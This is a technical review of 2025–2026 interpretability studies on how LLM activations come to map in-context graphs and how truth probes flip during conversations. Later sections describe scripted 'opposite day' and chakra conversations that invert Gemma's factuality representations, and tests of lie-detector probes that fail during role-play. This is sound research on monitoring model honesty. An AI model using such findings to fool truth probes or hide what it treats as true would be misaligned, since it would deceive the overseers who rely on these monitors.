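Suppose 16 words form a ring, and each layer replaces a word's value with half its own value plus half the average of its two neighbors. A pattern that rises and falls once around the ring keeps 96% of its strength in each layer and 68% after ten layers. One that rises and falls four times keeps half in each layer and 0.1% after ten. A pattern that alternates from word to word disappears after one layer. The patterns that remain vary slowly around the ring, and they are the ones that draw it. Energy falls without reaching zero because even the smoothest pattern that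 can draw a ring differs somewhat between neighbors.

Yang and colleagues compared the map the theory predicts for a grid with the one in Llama-3.1-8B's activations after more than 2,300 tokens and found a close match, including the bunching at the edges. They also checked the theory's assumption about attention and found that more than 72% of the attention weight went to the same word, its neighbors or the first token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total includes attention to the first token, which carries no information about the graph.

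The theory predicts no threshold in context length at which the map should suddenly appear, because the bound shrinks smoothly, with no critical value of k. Another experiment also fits a gradual process. When Yang and colleagues made 1% of the steps in a walk jump to a random word, the model itself gradually stopped predicting invalid moves as the context grew.

But the theory doesn't rule out a threshold either. It only puts an upper bound on the error, which could still drop suddenly below that bound. If some attention heads began to pick out neighbors only after a certain amount of context, the theory wouldn't explain the change, because it takes that part of the model as given. And because every word appears at the start, the theory skips most of the period when the model first encounters the words, which is when Park and colleagues saw the accuracy curve bend on small graphs.

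### Replications with better measures

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated the experiment with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. They used grids of 16 and 25 words and also straight lines of the same sizes. They divided the Dirichlet energy by the same sum taken over all pairs of words:

E_norm = Σ_{i,j} A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ_{i,j} ‖h_i − h_j‖²

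Scaling all the vectors or adding the same vector to each leaves this ratio unchanged. On a five-by-five grid, the ratio is about 0.13 if neighbors are no closer together than other pairs of words, because 40 of the 300 pairs are neighbors. It is 0.016 if the vectors form a perfect flat grid.

Their second measure, distance correlation, compares the distance between two words' vectors with the number of steps between the words in the graph. Unlike energy, it also measures whether words many steps apart in the graph have vectors that are far apart.

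Both measures generally improved as the context grew, so the main finding doesn't depend on the scale of the activations or on one family of models. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) also supports it. The paper used a linear probe on the activations of a small Qwen model to identify which words were linked, on five kinds of graph.

The timing is much less regular. Lepori and colleagues looked for the context length at which the distance correlation in two late layers was highest. The table gives these lengths in words for grids and in pairs for lines.

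| Model | 16-word line | 25-word line | 16-word grid | 25-word grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,300 | 1,500 | 300 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 450 | 500 | 850 | 1,550 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,200 | 1,350 | 350 | 650 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 150 | 200 | 100 | 800 |

Neither model size nor graph size predicts these numbers well. They come from prompts that present the words as the start of the model's own reply. When the words were in the user's message instead, the best length for OLMo on the 16-word line moved from 150 to 1,400. A peak need not mark a transition point, and if the correlation is nearly flat over a long stretch, small fluctuations can move its peak a long way. Still, it would be hard to identify a single length at which the reorganization happens from these results.

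In some cases the geometry formed and then deteriorated. OLMo's activations quickly came to reflect the 16-word line, for example, but this arrangement collapsed much later in the prompt. The smoothing theory does not predict this collapse, because under the theory activations only get closer to their fixed vectors as the context grows. Something the theory holds constant, perhaps the attention pattern, must have changed.

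Different measures of the same activations can also give conflicting results. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B again in *Belief or Circuitry?*, using a ring of 16 words. The first two components showed only part of the ring at 200 tokens, near the transition in accuracy, but showed it clearly at 1,400 tokens. Normalized energy did not fall, however. It was 0.785 at short context lengths and 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, with an uncertainty of 0.076.

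On the energy scale used by Kowalyshyn and colleagues, which differs from that of Lepori and colleagues, words placed at random would score about 1.07 on average and a perfect ring about 0.08. An energy of 0.828 means that most of the variation between the words did not follow the ring, even when the map showed the ring clearly. The geometry and the behavior "move together", as Kowalyshyn and colleagues put it, only on the map, because the energy measure showed no reorganization whose timing could be compared with the change in behavior.

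## Whether the graph geometry drives the predictions

A model could arrange its activations like the graph without using that arrangement to choose the next word. Park and colleagues believed the arrangement helps with prediction, writing that the reorganization "allows the model to perform well" at graph tracing. In 2026 several researchers tested this by altering activations or switching off parts of the model, and reached different conclusions.

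Park and colleagues had already tried a simple version of such a test. They moved the activation at the last word of the prompt along the first two principal components to the average position of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction after this change was a neighbor of that word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Moving the activation along three components raised this to 68%. They concluded that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

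These results don't show that the model uses the map, because the components that form the map also help distinguish the words. If moving "apple" to the position of "sand" makes later layers treat the current word as "sand", then any mechanism that looks up what followed "sand" earlier in the prompt will predict the neighbors of "sand".

### Copying without a map

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that the model can predict valid next words without using the graph's geometry. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, an induction circuit makes the model more likely to predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Every step of a walk leads to a neighbor, so every word the circuit copies is a valid answer.

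To test this, Arditi ranked all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B to find the circuit's two parts, previous-token heads and induction heads. The ranking used random 32-token sequences, each repeated once. Arditi then set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero and measured accuracy on the 16-word grid, averaged over 16 walks.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Map of the words |
|---|---|---|
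| None | about 0.90 | Grid |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Grid |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | No clear grid |
| 32 other heads, chosen at random | about 0.85 | Not shown |

Removing the top induction heads cut accuracy by more than half, but the grid was still present in the activations, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. Removing the previous-token heads damaged both the grid and the copying, so we can't tell from that result whether the grid is necessary.

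The conference abstract of Arditi's post says that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Random guessing among the 16 words would score about 0.20, but the model still reached 0.40 without its top 32 induction heads and kept improving as the prompt grew. Induction heads outside the top 32 might explain the remaining performance, but so might a different mechanism.

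Arditi explains the grid as a side effect of the previous-token heads. These heads add information about the previous word to the current word's activation, and in a walk the previous word is always a neighbor. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's vector then contains a mixture of its neighbors' vectors:

ẽ_i = e_i + (1/|N(i)|) · Σ_{j in N(i)} e_j

Here e_i is the original vector for word i, N(i) is the set of its neighbors, and |N(i)| is the number of neighbors. Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random 4,096-dimensional vector and applied this formula once. The first two principal components showed no structure beforehand and a clear grid afterward.

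One round of mixing is enough because mixing favors patterns that vary slowly across the graph, as in the smoothing theory of Yang and colleagues. On a ring of 16 words, the two patterns that draw the ring account for about 13% of the variation between random vectors. After one round, they account for about 37%, more than any other pair.

Individual activations in Llama also fit this explanation. The activation for "math" tended to lie between the average position of "math" and that of the word before it, whether that word was "plane" or "egg". But Arditi acknowledges that the formula is a simplification. A real head passes on a compressed and transformed version of the previous word, and many layers then process the result.

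As Arditi points out, the explanation also leaves open why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Averaging may be part of the answer, because each occurrence of a word mixes in only the one neighbor that came before it. For a word with four neighbors, three occurrences include an average of 2.3 different neighbors, and twelve include 3.9. But Arditi averaged over only the latest 200 tokens, which contain about twelve occurrences of each word whether the prompt has 200 tokens or 1,400. Averaging therefore can't explain changes after the first few hundred tokens. Arditi suggests that the theory of Yang and colleagues may explain the timing more fully.

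### Removing the map or moving along it

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tried to remove the map without changing the heads. The map lay in similar directions of activation space across walks when the same words kept their places on the grid, but the directions hardly overlapped when Ransome shuffled those places. This fits neighbor mixing, in which a word's vector depends on the words around it.

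Ransome combined the maps from ten walks into three directions and removed them from the activations. On ten prompts of 1,500 tokens, average accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions left accuracy at 89.7%. Ransome concluded that the geometry is an important part of how the heads produce correct predictions, not just a byproduct.

But random directions are a weak comparison. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average less than 0.1% of the variation in the activations, so removing them should do almost nothing. A fairer comparison would remove three directions that separate the words equally well but don't form a map of the graph. Without that comparison, the drop to 69.5% could mean that the model uses the map, or only that it uses these directions to identify the current and previous words, which an induction circuit would also have to do.

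Ransome also found that switching off the top two "copy heads" and removing the map together hurt accuracy more than doing either alone. (Judging by the matching accuracies, the copy heads are what Arditi calls previous-token heads.) Switching off the top 32 heads left accuracy at 28%, and also removing the map lowered it to 20%, the level of random guessing. Ransome took this as evidence that the heads and the map contribute partly separately. But the effects could also add up if both interventions partly disrupted a single mechanism. Both were partial, because the remaining heads can still write into the three directions and the heads that Ransome switched off also wrote into others.

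Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama-3.1-8B walks of 2,048 words on a 25-word grid and fitted a curved surface through each word's average activation at layer 28. They then replaced the last activation in the prompt with successive points along the surface from one word to another. The model's predictions moved smoothly across the grid, and distances along the surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between the predictions. They conclude that the geometry is "not merely incidental".

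But layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where the activation largely determines the next word. Words with similar predictions should therefore have similar activations there, regardless of how the model arrived at the predictions. An induction circuit in earlier layers could produce the same correspondence. The experiment shows that the late activations control the output, but not that the model used a map to compute those activations.

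### Using the graph for something else

Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use what they have learned about the graph for a different purpose. They call a representation deployable in a context if it causally affects the model's response there, and inert if it doesn't, even if a researcher can read it from the activations. A representation can be deployable at one point in a prompt and inert at another.

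In one experiment, the model had to give the next word of a walk. In some prompts the walk began the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In others the walk was in the user's message, so several formatting tokens separated its last word from the answer. The three Gemma models and OLMo reliably gave a valid word when continuing their own reply but struggled after the formatting tokens. The map was about equally good in both cases, and lengthening the walks to 1,500 tokens didn't help.

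An induction circuit would be expected to fail this way, because it searches for earlier occurrences of the current token, and after the formatting tokens the current token is no longer a word from the walk. The result adds to Arditi's evidence that the map alone is not enough, and does so without damaging the model. It doesn't show that the map has no effect while the model is continuing a walk.

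Lepori and colleagues then gave models a harder task, which they call adaptive world modeling. After the walk, the prompt listed examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two rows below it on the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was about 40% on the 16-word grid. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty.

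Even 40% may overstate how well the models used the graph. For a rule that moves one row down, picking a random neighbor from the walk would be right 33% of the time. For the rule that moves two rows down, Lepori and colleagues showed six examples, which used 12 of the 16 words. That left three unused words besides the one in the question, so a model that picked one of them at random would also be right a third of the time.

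The words' activations also matched the graph less closely in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues see this as a sign that models don't carry the representation over to the new task. Neighbor mixing would also weaken the match, because the token just before a word in a list of examples is usually not one of its grid neighbors.

They also tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Some of these models did much better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid, so they failed mainly at working out the grid or at using it once they had worked it out. Researchers can't inspect these models' activations to find out which.

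### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to separate copying from inference by mixing walks on two graphs, a grid and a ring of 16 words each. They built prompts from segments of about 100 tokens and varied the share that came from the ring. They concluded that Llama-3.1-8B both copies and infers, using induction circuits alongside a representation of the whole graph.

Part of their evidence comes from accuracy curves. They fitted these with the belief-dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues, but made the prior b depend on how complex the graph is:

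b = b₀ − λ·C

C is the number of links multiplied by the number of bits needed to label a word, which gives 24 × 4 = 96 bits for the grid and 16 × 4 = 64 bits for the ring. The fitted λ was positive, so the model started with a lower prior probability for the grid than for the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying could not produce this difference because induction heads work the same way on every graph.

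With only two graphs, however, λ is just the difference between the two fitted priors divided by 32, so it is positive whenever the grid has the lower prior, whatever the reason. In the condition where both graphs used the same words, b₀ also reached the limit of its allowed range in the fit, which makes the estimate less reliable.

Copying could also take longer on the grid. Counting both directions, the grid has 48 possible moves and the ring has 32, so 960 tokens contain about 20 examples of each move on the grid and 30 on the ring. A circuit whose confidence in a move grows each time the move appears would need about one and a half times as much context for the grid. A perfect copier would not need the extra context, because any word that has already followed the current one is a valid answer.

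The grid's transition point also came later when more of the prompt came from the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues say simple copying can't explain this either. But a prompt that is half ring moves has only half as many grid moves, so a circuit that merely counts moves would need a prompt about twice as long to reach the same count.

Their evidence from activations has similar problems. When each graph supplied half of the prompt, maps of both appeared in what they describe as separate, orthogonal sets of principal components. They argue that copying would produce a single blend. But principal components are orthogonal by construction, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how well the components align with each graph. Neighbor mixing would add the neighbors from both graphs to each word's vector, and principal components might partly separate the two contributions.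 Simulating this with random vectors, as Arditi did for a single grid, would show how much of the pattern neighbor mixing can't explain.

Their energy measure does not support the claim either, because normalized energy on the ring did not fall as the prompt grew. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found a value of 0.828 at 1,400 tokens. On the same scale, random vectors have an energy of 0.40 after one round of neighbor mixing and about 0.84 after mixing at a quarter of that strength. Even weak mixing could therefore account for as much structure as they measured.

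The interventions test more directly whether the geometry drives the predictions. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Kowalyshyn and colleagues made 200 pairs of prompts, each with a grid walk and a ring walk that ended in the same word. They measured the average logit of that word's neighbors on the grid minus the average logit of its neighbors on the ring. Then they copied the last activation from the grid prompt into the ring prompt.

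| Layer | Share of the grid preference transferred | Contrast for links missing from the ring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.8 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.0 |

The last column covers only neighbors whose link with the final word never appeared in the ring prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take the positive values in late layers as evidence that the model does more than repeat moves it has seen. But the transplanted activation comes from a 1,400-token grid walk that contains about 29 examples of each move. By a late layer, an induction circuit could already have copied the right neighbors into that activation. Convincing evidence of inference would require testing links that are missing from both prompts.

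The high value at layer 30 is also almost guaranteed, because only one layer comes after it. Many heads after layer 16 can still look up moves in the ring prompt, which may be why the contrast at that layer is negative.

Finally, Kowalyshyn and colleagues computed the average difference between activations on grid and ring prompts and added it to new ring prompts. At five times its natural size, this steering vector recovered 0.449 of the difference in preference between the two graphs. Random vectors of the same size recovered 0.019, and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. So the activations contain a general grid-versus-ring direction that affects the predictions. But at its natural size the steering vector recovered only 0.087, and it had much less effect on links missing from the prompt.

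That direction may also represent something simpler than the shape of the graph. A walk on the grid visits the inner words twice as often as the corners, while a walk on the ring visits all words equally. If the words kept the same places across prompts, a vector that favored the inner words would tend to raise the logits of grid neighbors.

### Whether either mechanism is sudden

Most of these interventions show what a model relies on late in a long prompt, but not when it began relying on it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues patched and steered only at 1,400 tokens, and Wurgaft and colleagues used walks of 2,048 words. Arditi gives whole accuracy curves, which keep climbing without the top induction heads but level off without the top previous-token heads. These curves show which heads the improvement depends on, but not that any of them switches on at a particular length.

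If copying does most of the work, accuracy can rise slowly and then quickly without any change of mechanism. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied small transformers trained on random sequences and showed that their induction heads can act as smoothed counters. In the simplest case, the probability that word m comes next is

p(m) = (N(m) + α) / (N + αV)

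N is the number of times the current word has occurred before, N(m) is the number of times m followed it, and V is the vocabulary size. The constant α gives some probability to words that have never followed the current one. It comes from the head's attention to a special token at the start of the text.

On a graph walk, every word that has followed the current one is a valid answer. If the vocabulary is large, the total probability of valid answers is therefore about N/(N + c), where c = αV. The log-odds of a valid answer are ln(N/c), so each doubling of the context adds 0.69 nats.

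On the 16-word grid, N is about a sixteenth of the prompt's length. With c = 7, chosen so that accuracy reaches 90% at 1,000 tokens as it does in Llama, the formula gives these values:

| Tokens | Accuracy | Log-odds of a valid answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | −2.4 |
| 30 | 21% | −1.3 |
| 100 | 47% | −0.1 |
| 300 | 73% | +1.0 |
| 1,000 | 90% | +2.2 |

On a logarithmic axis, the log-odds form a straight line and accuracy forms an S-shaped curve, to which researchers could again fit a transition point. Smoothed copying could therefore produce the slow and fast phases that Park and colleagues' perfect-copying baselines failed to match. It is still unknown whether smoothed copying fits Llama's measured curve, since the transformers D'Angelo and colleagues trained had only two layers and a vocabulary of five symbols.

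Showing that the geometry drives the predictions also wouldn't settle whether they change suddenly. The effect of the grid-versus-ring vector grew almost in proportion to its strength, from 0.087 at its natural size to 0.180 at twice that and 0.449 at five times, with no sign of a threshold. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along the curved surface, the predictions changed gradually, but when they moved it in a straight line between the same two words, the predictions jumped from one part of the grid to another. So steady movement inside the model can produce either a smooth or an abrupt change in behavior, depending on the path.

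The clearest abrupt change in these experiments occurred in tests by Lepori and colleagues, where a few formatting tokens made reliable predictions unreliable while the map of the graph stayed about the same.

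## When a probe's reading flips during a conversation

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a probe for factual accuracy can label answers factual at the start of a conversation and non-factual a few turns later, or the reverse. This could mean that the model changed what it treats as true, but a probe's label can also flip for other reasons.

### What a fixed probe measures

A linear probe computes a score from an activation:

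s = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a direction in activation space and b is a constant. Researchers set w and b using labeled examples, and the probe labels an answer "factual" if the score s is above zero. A fixed probe keeps the same w and b for the whole conversation. A slow drift in the score can therefore flip the label at a turn that had no special effect, just as a slow drift can change a model's top answer.

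The probe's direction can also stop matching the concept. Suppose factual and non-factual answers stay the same distance apart in activation space, but the line between them rotates by 20 degrees every turn. A fixed probe measures only the separation along its own direction, which is proportional to the cosine of the angle, while a probe refitted to labeled answers at each turn measures all of it.

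| Turn | Angle | Separation on the fixed probe | Separation on a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 40° | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 80° | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 100° | −0.17 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 140° | −0.77 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 180° | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The fixed probe's reading reverses between turns 4 and 5, even though the rotation is steady and the model loses no information.

Yang, Chan and colleagues found a rotation like this inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Representations in Motion* (2026). They told the model either to be honest or to lie, and fitted a separate factuality direction for each instruction at each layer. True and false statements remained easy to separate under both instructions. But the two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers, at right angles in later ones, and nearly opposite by the end. A late-layer probe trained on honest prompts would therefore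 misclassify statements when the model was told to lie. This rotation happens across layers in a single forward pass, not as the prompt gets longer.

Text that has no bearing on a statement's truth can also change a probe's output. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that this often happened when they put unrelated sentences or random characters before a statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, report that asking a model to judge correctness also significantly alters the geometry of its truth directions.

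The experimenter supplies the labels, so a refitted probe shows where the factual and non-factual answers lie, but not which of them the model treats as true. If the refitted direction is 180 degrees from the original, the two groups have changed places. The direction may now have the opposite meaning, or the model may now treat the false answers as true. We can't tell which from the activations of those answers alone.

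### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They collected a balanced set of yes/no questions, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "yes". They gave Gemma each question with each possible answer and recorded the activation at the answer token. They trained logistic regressions on 90% of the questions to separate factual from non-factual answers, and tested them on the remaining 10%.

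They summarized the result in a margin score:

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, q_i is a question, a_i⁺ is its factual answer and a_i⁻ is its non-factual one. A negative margin means the non-factual answers score higher overall. The subtraction removes any shift that affects both answers equally. If a conversation lowers the two scores from 3 and −3 to −1 and −7, the probe labels both answers non-factual, but the margin is still 6. A negative margin is therefore better evidence of a reversal than a flipped label. But the margin is a sum over questions, so it can decline smoothly while individual questions flip at different turns.

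In the first test, a user declared that it was "opposite day" and the scripted reply played along, followed by two questions with wrong answers. The margin shrank substantially after the first exchange and became negative over the next two. A similar probe for ethics also reversed. Gemma's accuracy on general science questions fell from 99% to 12%, so the probe may have tracked the answer Gemma treated as appropriate, which in ordinary prompts is usually the true one.

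To remove this confusion, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the direction on a mix of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labeling the answers in both by whether they were factually correct. They used this more robust direction for the remaining conversations.

### Consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two scripted conversations to Gemma as if Gemma had written them, and tested it after each turn. One, taken from an earlier publication, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

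The margin for generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, roughly held. The margin for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", turned negative in both cases. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
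| General science | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The generic questions are an important control. If the direction had simply come to mean its opposite, they would have reversed too. The change was therefore specific to a topic, though not perfectly so, since accuracy on the identity questions also dropped after the conversation in which the model claims to be a god. (The consciousness results depend on counting a denial of consciousness as the factual answer. The chakra questions are less open to dispute.)

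The margin reversed in a similar way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma live, keeping the user's messages nearly the same. In another script, two language models argued over whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

A single exchange could partly undo the reversal. When a user told Gemma that it was being evaluated and the scripted reply criticized its earlier claims about chakras, the margin moved much of the way back, but not above zero. Science-fiction stories had less effect than the conversations. A story about a civilization inside the sun changed the margin very little, and one about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more. There were only two stories, and they also differed from the conversations in content and format, so it is hard to say how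 much of the difference came from the fictional framing.

The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer and added it to the activations. Without a conversation, this pushed Gemma toward answering "yes" to the chakra questions, but after the chakra conversation it pushed Gemma toward "no". The effect on the consciousness questions was similar in both contexts. The belief-dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues can't describe the chakra result, because in that formula a steering vector adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains.

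### One reading per turn

Most of these experiments measure once per turn, and a turn, which includes a user's message and the model's reply, can run to hundreds of tokens. If the margin is 5 after one turn and −5 after the next, the change could have happened at a single token or built up steadily over 400 tokens. The results show that the reading can reverse within a few turns, but not that it does so abruptly. In the opposite-day case, the only one with a clear intermediate reading, the change took more than one turn.

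Researchers could cut a conversation at any token and append the test question, but the question can disturb what they want to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tracked probes for states such as happy versus sad through ten-turn conversations with eight models. They compared the probe score at the start of the model's answer to a rating question with the score at the start of its next ordinary reply. The question shifted the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. Lampinen and colleagues asked questions at every point, including the baseline, so a constant shift would cancel out, but a shift that depends on the conversation would not. They acknowledge that asking a question might change the role Gemma is playing.

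A readout can also saturate. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) took yes/no readings from a model's log-probabilities during persuasive dialogues. About 83% of the readings had an absolute value above 0.95, close to one extreme or the other, with a thin transition region between. Such a reading can easily move from one extreme to the other between two measurements, even if the underlying log-odds change steadily.

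### Playing a role or changing what counts as true

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-playing, in which the representations adapt to the role the conversation gives the model. Their strongest evidence is the argument between two models. Everything both sides have said stays in the context, so if the representations were responding only to accumulated evidence, they should not flip back each time the speaker changes.

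They also point out that replayed and live conversations had similar effects. This is weaker evidence, because a transformer's activations depend only on the tokens so far, so an identical conversation would produce the same activations whoever had written it. The live test shows that Gemma's own replies can lead to the same reversal, but this doesn't favor role-playing over a change of belief.

Even if the model is role-playing, it is also unclear what the probe measures. The direction might track what is true according to the current speaker. Training the probe on opposite-day examples would not prevent this, because someone who gives opposite answers as a game still knows the real ones, whereas the speaker in the chakra conversation appears to believe the false claims.

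Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of confusion in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They used three kinds of prompt. The first described a character who privately holds a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13, and may or may not say so. The second made the false answer more likely, and the third made it the only answer that followed a formatting instruction. Each of the eight existing probes they tried failed at least one of these tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. It also best separated true from false answers when Gemma 3 27B and two other models played characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. During role-play, a probe can therefore still detect what the ordinary assistant would say, even when other probes give the wrong reading. The characters came from short system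 prompts, though, and nobody has reported the same result for the long chakra conversation.

Further evidence suggests that role-play can leave truth representations mostly in place. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, using either a system prompt or up to 32 biographical questions and answers. They compared false claims the figure would have accepted with false claims the figure would have rejected. A truth probe rated the claims the figure would have accepted slightly higher, but not high enough to place them among true statements.

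This seems to conflict with the reversals in Gemma, but the two cases used different models, probes and test items (standalone statements in one, answers to questions in the other). The content of the prompt may matter most, since a few facts about Darwin's life give a model less basis for treating his biology as correct than a conversation in which it has already argued at length for the disputed claims.

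A short prompt can flip a probe's reading when the claims are controversial. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They applied fixed truth and morality probes that had been trained on uncontroversial statements with no persona. The probes stayed accurate on ordinary statements, except for one whose accuracy dropped from 97% to 88%. On disputed statements, their readings followed the persona. Depending on the probe, the median probability that a conservative moral position was "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one.

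Kozlowski and colleagues also refitted directions within each persona. Across 9,493 common words, those closer to "liberal" tended to be closer to "good" under the liberal persona (correlation 0.75). Under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" tended to be closer to "good" (0.79), and without a persona there was no relationship. The single-sentence instruction changed how the model's concepts relate to one another, which is more than steady movement along a fixed direction. This kind of reorganization therefore doesn't need a long context.

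The same change can therefore involve both role-playing and a reorganization of representations. The swings in the two-sided argument and the partial recovery after the correction are evidence against a lasting change in what Gemma treats as true. They don't show that the change was superficial while it lasted, since Gemma got every chakra question wrong at the end of that conversation.

### Watching a whole distribution

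A yes/no label can't represent an intermediate state. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having Llama-3.2-1B predict numbers. The prompt was a list of random whole numbers from 0 to 999, each a single token, so the softmax gave a probability for every possible next number. The first 1,000 numbers came from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and then the mean switched to 700.

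The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700. Their standard deviation rose and took about 300 tokens to settle back to 100. In between, the model went through a phase of high entropy, meaning that it spread its probability over many numbers. (For a normal distribution, doubling the standard deviation adds 0.69 nats of entropy.)

A label that recorded only whether the predicted mean was closer to 300 or 700 would show a single flip and miss that phase. It would also be the same for very different predictions, such as the three in the table that all have a mean of 500.

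| Prediction | Standard deviation | Chance that the next number is between 400 and 600 |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow peak at 500 | 100 | 68% |
| One broad peak at 500 | 224 | 35% |
| Two narrow peaks, at 300 and 700 | 224 | 16% |

A narrow peak means the model has a single estimate, halfway between the old mean and the new one. Two peaks mean it is averaging over two hypotheses, that the old source continues or that a new one has replaced it. The measured rise in standard deviation rules out a narrow peak that slides from 300 to 700. But the last two rows have the same mean and standard deviation, so telling them apart requires the full distribution.

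The mean can also change this fast without a special internal event. Sarfati and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer that assumes the source of the numbers never changes. After 100 new numbers, that observer would predict a mean of only 336, and the model moved much faster. But an observer that allowed for a switch would also move quickly, because on average each new number favors a mean of 700 over 300 by 8 nats, or odds of about 3,000 to 1. When the source switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster to later switches, as if it had learned that switches were likely.

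The study also shows how a fixed probe can fail without any reversal. As the mean of the input increases, the model's activations move along a curve. A probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate as the test means got further from those values, although probes trained on the full range of means identified the mean well at every layer.

### What a model says and what it does

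Different measures of the same model's behavior can also change at different times. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models' stated beliefs by asking them to choose between two opposing statements. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool or action implied a position. They repeated both tests after the models had debated another model, read long texts or done research online.

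| Model and activity | Stated beliefs that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

Stated beliefs sometimes shift more than actions and sometimes less, so they are not just a more sensitive measure of the same change. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, stated beliefs changed early and then leveled off, while actions kept changing. The length at which a model seems to change its mind therefore depends on whether researchers measure its stated beliefs or its actions. Geng and colleagues did not examine activations, so it is unknown whether either measure follows an internal change more closely.

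Both measures also have a threshold, because a model can only pick one side. Geng and colleagues separately asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. When the persuader used factual information, GPT-5 changed sides in 72.7% of cases and its agreement moved by an average of 29.4 points. When the persuader appealed to values, GPT-5 changed sides less often (60.8%), but its agreement moved further (35.6 points).

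## Measurements that can separate the explanations

A sharp change in behavior and a reorganization inside the model can each happen without the other. Of the eight tests below, the first four use only the model's output probabilities and mainly measure how sharp a change is. The next three use activations to check whether the model has started to work differently. The last uses prompts in which the evidence changes direction partway through.

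### Log-odds at every length

If a model accumulates evidence gradually, each example should change the log-odds by about as much as the previous one, or a little less, even where the top answer flips. If something switches on at a particular length, the change there should be several times larger than those on either side. Plotting the log-odds against the number of examples on both a linear and a logarithmic axis shows whether a bend appears on only one of them. Bigelow and colleagues plotted their curves against N^(1−α) and estimated α from the same experiments. Fitting the axis to the same data can straighten a real bend, so it is safer to estimate α from other prompts.

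Tasks with more than two answers can produce false kinks. Suppose the logit of the right label rises by 0.2 with each example, the logit of one wrong label falls by 0.3, and the logit of another stays constant. The log-odds of the right label over the strongest wrong label rise by 0.5 per example until the falling logit drops below the constant one, and by 0.2 after that. The graph has a kink even though every logit changes linearly. Plotting the log-odds of the right label over each wrong label separately avoids this.

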